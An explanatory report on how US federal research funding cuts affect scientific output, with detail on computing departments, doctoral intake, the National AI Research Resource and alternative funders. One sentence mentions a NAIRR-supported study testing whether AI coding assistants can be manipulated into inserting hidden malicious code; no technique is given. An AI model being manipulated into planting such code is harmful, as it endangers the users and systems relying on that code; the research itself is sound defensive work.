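Researchers with more grants usually publish more, but good researchers win more grants and would publish more anyway. Suppose a professor who writes six papers a year wins a grant and then writes seven, while a professor who writes three is turned down and still writes three. The funded professor now publishes four more papers a year than the other, but the grant added only one. Agencies also tend to put money into fields where discoveries are coming quickly, and papers and patents would increase there even without the extra money.

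The HHMI study of biologists gave more weight to similar scientists, but this corrects only for qualities that can be measured, such as earlier papers. Another method is to study a funding shock, a sudden change in research money that the affected researchers did not cause. Comparing their output before and after the shock can show the effect of the money.

Sudden cuts to a research area happen because budgets are limited. In slides for a 2022 talk, Babina, He and colleagues quote an NIH official saying that when Congress asks for more work on Alzheimer's disease, the agency may spend less on hip fractures. Such a cut doesn't mean that hip-fracture research was failing or that its researchers had become less capable.

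### How the main study defines a cut

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) used the records of all research grants at 22 US universities between 2001 and 2017. The records list each grant's funder and everyone it paid, from professors to undergraduates. The researchers linked these people to patents, to papers in the biomedical database PubMed, and to tax and census records of where they worked.

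The federal government gives each of its funding programmes a code, and many codes correspond to a narrow field, such as "Cardiovascular Diseases Research". Babina and colleagues counted a programme as suddenly cut if it met three conditions:

1. Its federal money fell by at least 40 percent from one year to the next.
2. The money later returned to its old level.
3. The money had not risen or fallen by more than 30 percent in either of the two years before the cut.

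Sixty-one programmes met these conditions. Another 210 never lost more than 40 percent in a year and served as the comparison. A researcher counted as affected if more than half of their funding had come from one of the 61 programmes before the cut. That gave about 1,300 affected researchers and 16,700 others.

For example, funding for the Agriculture Department's animal health research programme fell from $5 million to nothing in 2009, although Congress had just renewed the programme's authority to run until 2012. The programme received $3 million the next year.

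Requiring a recovery excludes fields that lost money because they had run out of ideas. But it also excludes lasting cuts.

On average, the affected programmes lost about half their money but recovered in less than three years. The affected researchers' spending from federal grants fell by 28 percent and stayed lower. It fell by 39 percent for researchers whose grants were at least two years old, who probably needed new money soon, and by 20 percent for those with newer grants. Babina and colleagues suggest that a short gap in funding can do lasting damage because students move to other projects and the team looks for other funders.

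### How the comparison works

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose 100 researchers in a cut field published 30 papers a year before the cut and 27 after it, while 100 researchers elsewhere went from 30 to 32. The estimated effect is a loss of five papers, because the affected group would probably have gained two as well. In simplified form, the model is:

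output = *β* × (after the cut) + lead researcher + department in that year + error

The lead-researcher term removes lasting differences in talent and topic. The department term removes anything that affected a whole department in a given year, such as a hiring freeze. *β* is then the average effect of the cut.

An event study estimates the gap between the groups separately for each year, here from five years before the cut to five years after. The gap did not open before the cut, as it would have if the affected researchers had already been falling behind. Babina and colleagues also found no change after the cuts in the number of new firms or patents in related industries. A drop would have suggested that the technology itself was in decline.

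The article also examines 27 programmes whose funding suddenly rose. Papers increased and patents decreased, the reverse of what happened after cuts, though the estimates were noisier. The article reports that start-ups fell after these increases as well as after cuts, which does not fit this pattern of opposite effects unless the text contains an error.

### What changed after the cuts

The table converts the estimates in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* to yearly figures per 1,000 researchers. The percentages show each change relative to the average for the whole sample.

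| Per 1,000 researchers a year | Sample average | Change after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 302 | –47 (–15%) |
| Basic papers | 85 | –22 (–26%) |
| Patents | 2.8 | +3.9 (+139%) |
| Patents owned by a company | 0.2 | +0.5 (+250%) |
| Jobs at new high-tech firms | 2.3 | –1.8 (–80%) |

Professors account for the fall in papers, which began in the second or third year. The fall in total papers was no longer statistically significant when Babina and colleagues allowed for the possibility that researchers in the same department or field have good and bad years together. The falls in basic papers, highly cited papers and papers in prominent journals remained significant.

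Patents rose from the second year after the cut and stayed higher for at least five years. Babina and colleagues' figures give little support for their description of the extra patents as lower in quality. About 65 percent of the extra patents were in the less-cited group, compared with 68 percent of all patents in the sample. The extra patents were also cited by at least as wide a range of later inventions as usual.

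The start-up figure includes early employees as well as founders, because the study counts anyone who worked at a high-tech firm in the year it was founded. At the sample's average rate, 1,300 researchers would produce about three such jobs a year and about three people with a new patent, so the estimated effects on start-ups and patents are based on few cases each year. The drop in start-up jobs is statistically significant, but the true drop could plausibly be as small as a seventh.

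The cuts also made affected researchers about 30 percent less likely to work at a university afterwards. Laboratories averaged 2.6 people on their grants and lost an average of 0.4 people.

### The move to private money

Researchers' total funding fell by 14 percent, half the percentage drop in their federal funding. In fields that normally get some private money, private funding rose by an estimated 29 percent, but the range of uncertainty runs from a 5 percent fall to a 75 percent rise. The private share of a researcher's funding rose more clearly, by three percentage points from an average of 13 percent, and the federal share fell by four points from 80 percent.

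"Private" funding here includes money from nonprofit organisations as well as companies, so the study cannot show how much of the new money came from industry. The difference matters for computing because a foundation grant and a company contract may come with very different terms.

### Was the remaining research less basic and less open?

The remaining research was less basic by the study's main measure. Basic papers fell by about a quarter, while applied papers hardly changed. Papers cited in later patents rose by 29 percent, which also suggests a move towards practical work.

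The evidence on openness is less direct. Babina and colleagues consider three explanations for why cuts led to fewer papers and start-ups but more patents. Having less money should also have reduced patents, and a move to applied work should have increased start-ups. They think the best explanation is that private funders claim rights to the results, which leads to more patents and leaves researchers less free to publish or found a company.

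Contracts support this explanation. Babina and colleagues reproduce one between New York University's medical school and an unnamed company, under which the company keeps "all right, title and interest in and to the Results". Federal grants leave researchers much freer. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed the PageRank method for ranking web pages at Stanford on a federal grant, and could build Google on it partly because the government did not claim it.

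Among the patents that companies owned, more than 40 percent belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance. But companies owned only about one in eight of the extra patents. Universities or the researchers held most of the rest, and a company may have had an option to license some of them. Researchers who were short of grants may also have patented more in the hope of licensing income. The study shows that more work became private property, but not that private funders caused most of the change.

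### Does any of this apply to computing?

The article opens with DARPA's withdrawal from university computing in the early 2000s but does not measure its effects. Computer science is among the 17 departments in the data, but Babina and colleagues give no separate figures for it. They report that the effects they found came from the hard sciences, such as engineering and biomedicine, rather than the humanities.

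The study's findings are hard to apply to computing research. PubMed lists biomedical papers, so it misses most work in computing. The study's measure of how basic a paper is depends on how often the paper uses clinical terms, so almost any paper on algorithms would count as basic. NSF's computing directorate has a single programme code, and its budget never fell by close to 40 percent in a year during the period, so professors who relied on it would have been in the comparison group, if they were in the sample at all.

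### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Another way to separate the effect of money from that of talent is to compare people on either side of a funding cutoff. NIH scores proposals and largely funds those above a certain line. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won funding between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed it. The two groups were similar on all 11 characteristics measured beforehand, including earlier papers and citations. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

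Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by 12.6 percentage points, and most of the gap opened in the first year. Those who stayed published as many papers as the grant winners, and their work was cited more. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the top 5 percent by citations, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

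The near-miss group may have done better simply because its least determined members left. To test that, Wang and colleagues removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, so they think the setback itself improved the work of those who persisted.

If at least an eighth of the group leaves and the rest write highly cited papers a fifth more often, the group produces about as many highly cited papers as before but fewer papers overall. According to *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, an earlier study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used a similar design on NIH proposals from 1980 to 2000. Babina and colleagues report that it found grants increased both the number and quality of papers.

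The main weakness of this evidence for judging a budget cut is that these decisions did not shrink NIH's budget. Near-miss applicants could apply again. Over the first five years they received only $290,000 less from NIH than the winners, a small part of the value of one grant, and over the next five years the gap disappeared. After a lasting cut, many of them would not get that second chance. Some applicants who left the NIH system may also have stayed in science by moving to companies or other funders.

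### Drugs that rest on grants a smaller budget would have missed

Papers and patents are early signs of what research is worth, while new medicines appear much later. *What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, examines those medicines. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* explains that the team used reviewers' scores for NIH proposals to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that a 40 percent smaller budget would have excluded. They then traced links from those grants to 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, according to the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

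Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research* reports that about 59 percent of the new drugs studied had patents citing NIH-funded research, and 51 percent had patents citing research from the grants at risk. Only 7.1 percent had patents that directly acknowledged NIH support, and 2.5 percent had patents that acknowledged a grant at risk.

The 51 percent figure reflects how widely drug companies use public research, but it does not mean that half the drugs would never have existed without the at-risk grants. A patent may cite many papers, and the company might not have needed every one. The figure is also high largely because a drug can be linked to several grants, any of which might be cut. If a drug draws on four NIH grants and a random 40 percent of grants disappears, the chance that it loses at least one is 87 percent (1 – 0.6⁴). Among the drugs with any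 NIH link, the share linked to an at-risk grant was also about 87 percent. Almost any 40 percent of the grants would therefore probably have been linked to about half the drugs.

The direct acknowledgements are better evidence of whether the lowest-rated grants mattered. About 14 of the 40 drugs with direct support, or 35 percent, had acknowledged support from a grant that the smaller budget would have excluded. That is close to the 40 percent of the budget that would have been cut, so reviewers' scores seem to have been a poor guide to which grants would lead to drugs. However, the numbers are small, and the study leaves out vaccines and biological drugs and assumes that all parts of NIH would have been cut equally.

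The effects also took a long time to appear. Some of the grants dated from 1980 and some of the approvals from 2023, but the study does not estimate a typical delay. Software has no approval process like the one for drugs, so the delay in computing may be shorter.

### Public research and productivity

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of single programmes may not represent government research as a whole. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studies the whole country instead. It uses the history of research appropriations for five large federal agencies since the Second World War to identify big changes that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. It then examines what happened to business productivity, which is how much companies produce from given amounts of labour and equipment.

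More funding for nondefence research raised productivity in the long run. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent, meaning that each extra dollar in the stock of publicly funded research adds roughly $1.40 to $2.10 a year to business output.

These returns arrive slowly. ITIF (2023), a think tank that summarised the first version of *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, notes that agencies' research spending rises only gradually after an appropriation. The paper uses the estimates to model the increases that Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and finds that funding them in full would have raised productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more.

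The method's main weakness is that it relies on data from one country with a limited number of large budget changes. Over seven years, many other things affect an economy, and a few large programmes can strongly influence the average. The main estimate also excludes defence research, although the Defense Department is the largest federal funder of university computing.

### What might a 24 percent cut do to computing?

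The apparent 24 percent fall in federal computing obligations in FY2025 comes from an unreliable Air Force entry, which probably also explains why NCSES's *Federal obligations for basic research, by detailed field of R&D* lists basic computing research at $3.9 billion in FY2024 and $2.2 billion in FY2025. The calculation below takes 24 percent as a hypothetical cut, using the estimate for papers from *Cutting the Innovation Engine*. It depends on five assumptions:

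1. The federal money that universities spend on computing falls by 24 percent and stays there.
2. The effect is proportional to the cut, so half the cut has half the effect.
3. Computing papers respond to money as biomedical papers do.
4. Computing researchers depend on federal money as much as the researchers in the study, who got 80 percent of their funding from it.
5. A cut to a whole discipline acts like a cut to one narrow field.

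The result depends on whether the 24 percent is compared with the 50 percent of their money that the affected programmes in the study lost at first, or with the 28 percent fall in each researcher's federal spending. Both cuts led to the same 15 percent fall in papers.

| | Compared with the programme's loss | Compared with each researcher's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cut in the study | 50% | 28% |
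| Scaling factor | 24 ÷ 50 = 0.48 | 24 ÷ 28 = 0.86 |
| Estimated fall in papers | 7% | 13% |
| Range from statistical uncertainty alone | 2–13% | 4–23% |
| Papers lost by a department that publishes 200 a year | 14 | 26 |

The researcher's loss is the better comparison for a lasting cut, and the higher estimate is more suitable, because labs would eventually have to reduce their spending by the full 24 percent. The effect in the first year would be close to zero, as labs would still be spending earlier grants and publishing finished work.

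Correcting the fourth assumption by scaling for total funding lowers the estimated fall in papers to about 11 percent. Federal agencies pay for 66 percent of university computing research, so a 24 percent cut in federal money would remove about 16 percent of its total funding. For researchers who get 80 percent of their money from federal agencies, a 28 percent federal cut removes about 22 percent of their total funding.

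Private money would replace little of the loss. A 24 percent cut is about $620 million a year. If private funding rose by 25 percent, scaled down from the study's 29 percent, companies would add about $47 million to the $188 million they spent in FY2024. With nonprofit organisations included, the increase would be about $75 million, or 12 percent of the loss.

The effect of a cut closer to what universities have experienced so far would be hard to detect. Federal obligations to universities for basic research in all fields fell by 4.4 percent in FY2025, according to NCSES's *Summary of federal obligations and outlays for research, experimental development, and R&D*. The same arithmetic gives a 1 to 2 percent fall in papers, and the number of AI papers can change by more than that from one month to the next.

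### Why a broad, lasting cut may act differently

A researcher whose narrow programme loses money can apply to a neighbouring one, or wait two years for the money to return. The 1,300 affected researchers that Babina and colleagues studied were spread over 61 programmes, so few would have competed with each other for the same alternatives. If all of computing loses money at once, thousands of professors will apply to the same companies, foundations and remaining federal programmes. Each would have a lower chance of success than the researchers in the study.

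Money cut from one field also often goes to another, so some of the comparison group may have gained from the cuts. The gap between the groups would then be larger than the affected researchers' own losses. No scientists gain this way from a broad cut, so the same gap would not measure its total damage.

The effect of a cut also depends on how it is distributed. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (Brown, 2026) models a 40 percent federal cut at 146 research-intensive engineering schools, using spending records from Boston University, where a few professors account for much of the research money and many have very little. In the model, the share of schools where more than half the faculty spend less than $100,000 a year on research rises from 26 to 47 percent, and to almost 60 percent if the leading universities win a larger share of the remaining money. At the round figures used earlier,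 $100,000 pays for little more than one doctoral student. Many professors could be left with too little to run a group, so the effect of a deep cut may be worse than proportional. The model projects funding, not research output, and extrapolates from a single university.

A lasting cut would also change who enters the field. A programme can resume recruiting students after a two-year gap because its department still exists, but after ten years fewer new professors have trained and some groups have closed. British AI research took a decade to begin recovering after the Lighthill report.

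Some differences suggest that cuts to computing research may do less damage than the cuts in the study. Part of that damage probably came from the surprise, because teams lost people in the middle of a project. If universities know that a smaller budget is coming, they can admit fewer students and finish current projects. Computing researchers who leave a university can often keep doing research at a company, which is harder for specialists in animal health, but much of what the computing researchers find may then stay private.

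A broad cut is also harder to study, because it leaves few unaffected researchers for comparison. *Science under Threat?* (2026), an event study of economists' papers, relies partly on differences in when 53 universities announced hiring freezes, layoffs or smaller doctoral intakes in 2025. Universities that announced nothing may also have become more cautious, which would make the measured effect too small.

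## What have the recent cuts done to universities' capacity for AI research?

The clearest change so far is a drop in new doctoral students. A group of 63 computing departments took 15 percent fewer in computer science in 2025 than in 2024, though visa rules probably explain part of the drop. Shared computing capacity for academics has grown, because NSF has protected it better than grants. Extra money from companies, foundations and universities could roughly cover the cuts to computing research so far, but only about a quarter of the cut the administration has requested.

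### Fewer new students, more students in total

NSF surveys graduate students in science, engineering and health every year, most recently at 635 universities and colleges. The number of new full-time students fell by about 10 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026). That figure combines master's students, who mostly take courses and pay tuition, with doctoral students, who do much of the work in university labs.

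Total master's enrolment fell by 5 percent, to 481,200, while total doctoral enrolment rose by 1 percent, to 315,100, the highest the survey has recorded, even though fewer new doctoral students started. New students on temporary visas account for much of the decline. Their number fell by 19,903 (32.5 percent) in master's programmes and by 3,841 (16.2 percent) in doctoral programmes.

The best figures for computing come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of computing departments in North America. The table shows them alongside NSF's figures for all fields.

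| Change from the year before | Science, engineering and health | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| New full-time graduate students | –10% | – |
| New master's students | – | –15% |
| New doctoral students | – | –15% |
| All master's students | –5% | –25% |
| All doctoral students | +1% | +5% |

The two doctoral figures for computing cover computer science at the 63 departments, nearly all American, that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Their intake of new doctoral students peaked at 1,714 in 2021, dipped, and recovered to about 1,700 by 2024. In 2025 it fell to 1,446, still 18 percent above the intake in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

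The rise in total doctoral enrolment is weak evidence about the effects of the cuts. The Computing Research Association collects the number of new students for the current academic year but total enrolment for the previous one, so the record total of 10,056 doctoral students is for 2024–25. The record 1,351 doctorates that these departments awarded, up 16 percent in a year, are also from 2024–25, and most of those graduates had started around 2020.

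If a doctorate takes five years and the intake stays 15 percent lower, total enrolment will fall by about 3 percent a year for five years. The Computing Research Association expects fewer doctorates from the early 2030s, and then fewer candidates for academic jobs. A recovery in admissions next year would largely prevent these declines.

The fall in master's students started earlier. According to the survey, total enrolment had fallen 25 percent by 2024–25, from 59,107 to 44,363, mostly before the administration took office. The Council of Graduate Schools (2025) found that universities enrolled fewer new international graduate students in 2024 than in 2023, on average 72 fewer at large institutions, and thought that mathematics and computer science probably accounted for the decline. Across all sciences, full-time master's enrolment fell by 1 percent that year after growing by a third since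 2020, while full-time doctoral enrolment still grew by 2.3 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*.

### Was it money or visas?

A shortage of applicants did not cause the fall in new computing doctoral students. The Computing Research Association reports that the 63 departments received 35,490 doctoral applications in 2025, 78 percent more than in 2022. Applications from abroad rose by 88 percent and domestic applications by 44 percent. Doctoral programmes commonly take applications around December, so most of these people applied before the administration took office.

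Visas could explain much of the drop in doctoral intake. Among new computer science doctoral students whose residency was known, about 70 percent came from abroad. If the number of new visa holders in computing fell by 16.2 percent, as NSF found across all fields, that alone would have cut intake by about 11 percent.

But a drop in visa holders can also result from less money. Foreign students cannot hold NSF's graduate fellowships, so most depend on a professor's grant or a teaching job. A department unsure of its grants has to make fewer funded offers. The published figures do not separate students whom a department turned away from students who could not get a visa or chose another country.

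There is some direct evidence that money mattered. The Association of American Universities reports that some universities now let departments admit doctoral students only if the departments have enough federal or other support lined up, and that others paused admissions, including in AI. The association represents leading research universities and lobbies for federal research money, so it has an interest in describing the damage. An American Institute of Physics survey linked a fall in first-year physics graduate enrolment to both funding uncertainty and visas, according to APS News (2026). In April 2025, the institute had predicted a drop of about 13 percent.

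The timing suggests that departments were mainly reacting to cuts they feared. Most offers for autumn 2025 went out that spring, before most labs had lost any money. Admitting a doctoral student commits a department to five or six years of costs, so a credible threat to later budgets can reduce admissions immediately.

Separate figures suggest that PhD admissions have fallen in many fields. They fell by 15 percent in a year at 55 research universities, according to Association of American Universities data reported in The College Fix, which also quoted an expert who was not yet worried by the decline. International applications to those universities fell by 21 percent. If international applications also fall in computing, departments will lose part of the surplus of applicants that has so far let them fill every place they can pay for.

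### Faculty and departures abroad

Computing departments also have fewer professors. The departments that the Computing Research Association tracks over time lost 6.6 percent of their assistant professors, 1.1 percent of their associate professors and 5.4 percent of their full professors. Promotions can reduce the number of assistant professors, but they cannot explain a decline in all three ranks.

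The survey also found that 90 percent of departments lost at least one faculty member in 2025, which is close to what ordinary turnover would produce. In a department of 40 professors, each with a 4 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is 80 percent (1 – 0.96⁴⁰). The fall in total faculty numbers is better evidence of lost capacity, because it means that departments did not replace everyone who left. The survey does not show how much of the fall came from hiring freezes, retirements or moves to companies.

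Departments expect to hire 11.5 percent more assistant professors next year, but those plans depend on budgets that universities have not yet settled. Among new US doctoral graduates with a known job, the share in academia fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, while the share in industry rose from 55 to 61 percent. Industry's share was 63 percent in 2022, so the 2025 shift may be a return to the earlier pattern rather than an effect of the cuts.

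Few new graduates have gone abroad. Of the 1,472 new US computing PhDs whose departments knew where they went, 93 percent took their first job in the United States, 1.4 percent went to the European Union and 0.8 percent to Canada. Departments did not know where another 621 had gone, and people who leave the country may be harder to trace. These graduates finished in 2024–25, and many had accepted jobs before the cuts. Nobody appears to have counted the established computing professors who have moved to other countries since 2025.

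### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers and teachers free computing time, data and access to commercial AI models. NSF launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of companies and nonprofits. NAIRR allocates time that each partner offers on its own equipment and has no central machine.

According to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a professor applies for the pilot's computing time with a description of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers rate. A committee with a representative of every provider then matches successful requests to machines, sometimes for less time than the professor asked for. Professors get an answer within three months. Smaller start-up projects, for testing code, get an answer in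 two weeks and run for up to three months.

*Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education* (Apon, 2026) reported that NAIRR had supported more than 620 projects and 61 courses by January 2026. By September, NSF counted over 800 research projects. That is few for a programme open to every science, given that NSF's computing directorate alone supported more than 7,000 senior researchers in FY2017.

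The only public figures on how many requests NAIRR meets are from its first year. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025, an approval rate of at most 58 percent. The rate among reviewed requests may be higher, since some were probably still under review. But the approved projects also include requests that NAIRR met only in part.

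Canada publishes a better measure, the share of requested computing that applicants received. In its 2025 competition for academic computing, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) granted 84 percent of the ordinary computing time that researchers requested, but only 31 percent of the time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train most AI models.

### Who pays for it, and for how long

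The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026). In September NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) with a partner in Texas, and gave it $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The award pays for running NAIRR, not for research or new machines, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals. In 2023 the federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated that the full version, including hardware, would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year.

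NAIRR therefore depends on machines that other budgets pay for and on companies' goodwill. By April 2025, 266 projects had used resources from federal agencies and 172 had used industry's, with some using both. Industry's offers can change quickly. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

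Federal spending on shared computing has stayed steady so far. NSF's office for shared computing spent about $245 million in FY2024, and Apon reported $249 million for FY2025, although the office made fewer awards. NSF is still building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a group of machines that will cost about $457 million and should open in FY2027. The University of Texas at Austin leads the project. The administration's FY2027 request for NSF includes $81 million to continue construction but would cut most of the computing directorate's research spending.

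*NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post from Granted, which sells grant-writing software, contrasts funding for computing with funding for people. It reports that NSF expects to award 1,500 graduate fellowships in its next round, down from nearly 2,600.

### What an academic group can train

Academics' requests for computing time are the best recent guide to the scale of their work. Michael and Middelkoop give applicants an example of an excellent request, which asks for about 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour) plus time on Intel's AI chips. It covers 200 training runs for four sets of experiments. One run had earlier taken about 500 hours on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, so a machine with eight A100s could finish it in under three days. The whole request equals about six GPUs running for a year. Renting them at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $100,000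 to $150,000, more than a doctoral student costs for a year.

Dahan and colleagues list about 1,360 GPUs of the faster H100 generation on NAIRR's federally funded machines. Running nonstop, these would supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year, enough for roughly 240 requests of that size. Other federal programmes share the machines, so NAIRR gets only part of this. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, which would take all the listed H100-class GPUs more than two and a half years.

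Academics can therefore train moderate-sized models many times over, but nothing close to a leading commercial model. NAIRR has not changed that long-standing divide, and it mainly helps researchers who previously had little computing power. For example, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR machines to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

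Theory and tests of existing models need even less computing. Cornell researchers with one of NAIRR's small start-up allocations built a simulated world of ropes and knots and found that AI systems could untie simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex. Studies of how people use AI mainly need participants and access to a model.

Researchers can also do some work on very large models without training one. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project at Northeastern University, runs large models on shared machines and lets outside researchers examine and change their internal computations. A lab can, without owning the hardware, study how a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable settings) arrives at an answer. This works only for models whose developers release the parameters, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones.

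### Freedom to choose questions

There is much less direct evidence about freedom than about students or machines. In late 2025 Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit that studies higher education, surveyed researchers in all fields about subjects including funding and academic freedom, and 4,003 people in the United States responded. It had invited over 200,000 people, according to Ithaka S+R's *The US Researcher Survey 2025 Is Open* (2025), so only about 2 percent took part.

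Four thousand answers are plenty for precision, but the low response rate could seriously bias the results. If 20 percent of all researchers had changed their plans because of the cuts, and they were twice as likely as others to answer, the survey would put the share at 33 percent. Surveys like this can show what kinds of pressure researchers feel, but they don't reliably measure how many feel it.

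The rules of the growing programmes are firmer evidence. NAIRR accepts only projects with an AI component and gives priority to listed themes, such as using AI for scientific discovery and making AI more secure. Reviewers also judge a project's "potential for near-term progress", and researchers must use their allocation within 12 months. These last two rules make sense for sharing scarce machines, but they favour work that is ready to run over ideas that may need two years of false starts.

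In other ways, NAIRR protects academic freedom better than a typical company contract. It requires researchers to publish their results openly. Company representatives sit on the committee that matches projects to machines, but applicants who want only government machines can ask that outside partners not see their proposals.

Not all of the conditions are becoming tighter. Apon told researchers in January 2026 that NSF was merging its calls for proposals into fewer, broader programmes, which could leave professors more room to define their own topics. That will depend on how much money those programmes get, because if a broad call funds few proposals, applicants have a reason to propose whatever they think reviewers already favour.

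### What could fill the gap

Several sources could replace part of the lost federal money, and NSF is already combining its funds with those of companies. In 2025 it announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a coordinating hub, with Intel and the bank Capital One as partners. It also launched a project, led by the Seattle nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, to build open AI models for science. NSF is contributing $75 million to the project and Nvidia $77 million, according to an NSF newsletter. Both schemes fund a few large teams on themes NSF has chosen, so they do little for a professor who wants to study something else.

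Company donations of computing time are worth less than they may sound. Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave NAIRR one million H100 hours, according to NSF. That is enough to run 114 GPUs for a year or to fill 20 requests like the one above, and it would cost $2 million to $3 million to rent.

NSF also plans to spend roughly $100 million over five years on about ten state and regional AI hubs, which will train staff and coordinate local institutions. According to Granted, the members have to supply the computing. Universities, states or companies will therefore have to pay for the most expensive part.

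The next table shows estimates of how much money non-federal sources could add each year. The figures for companies and nonprofits are based on the earlier estimate that a large federal cut would raise the funding they provide by a quarter. The figure for universities is calculated by assuming that their spending on computing research keeps growing by about $70 million a year, as it did between FY2020 and FY2024. The table spreads Nvidia's contribution over five years.

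| Source | Size | Possible extra per year | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grants and contracts | $188 million in FY2024 | $47 million | Company and professor agree on the work |
| Nonprofit organisations | $110 million in FY2024 | $28 million | Each foundation sets its own themes |
| Universities' own money | $857 million in FY2024 | $70 million | Some of it only supplements outside grants |
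| Nvidia's share of the open-model project | $77 million in total | $15 million | One project, led by a nonprofit |
| Voltage Park's computing time | 1 million GPU-hours | $2–3 million | AI projects only; pays no wages |

These add up to about $160 million a year. The estimate is generous, because universities would probably have spent some of the extra money anyway, and some of Nvidia's contribution will not reach universities.

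The computing directorate's budget in FY2026 was probably $50 million to $150 million below its FY2024 level, a loss that $160 million from other funders could in principle cover. The administration's FY2027 request would cut the budget to $587 million below its FY2025 level, and the same $160 million would cover only 27 percent of that. Congress rejected a similar request for FY2026, so the larger cut may never happen. The smaller one is close to what has already happened, although NSF's delays in awarding grants may temporarily make the loss to labs larger.

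Universities' own money is the largest item in the table, and it may be the least secure. The master's programmes lost about 14,700 students. At $25,000 a year each, the round figure used earlier, the lost tuition would be about $370 million a year, nearly twice what companies spend on university computing research. The net loss would be smaller, because many students pay less than the full price and teaching now costs less. But the Computing Research Association warns of immediate effects on departments' income, and departments that collect less tuition have less to spend on doctoral students whose grants have run out.
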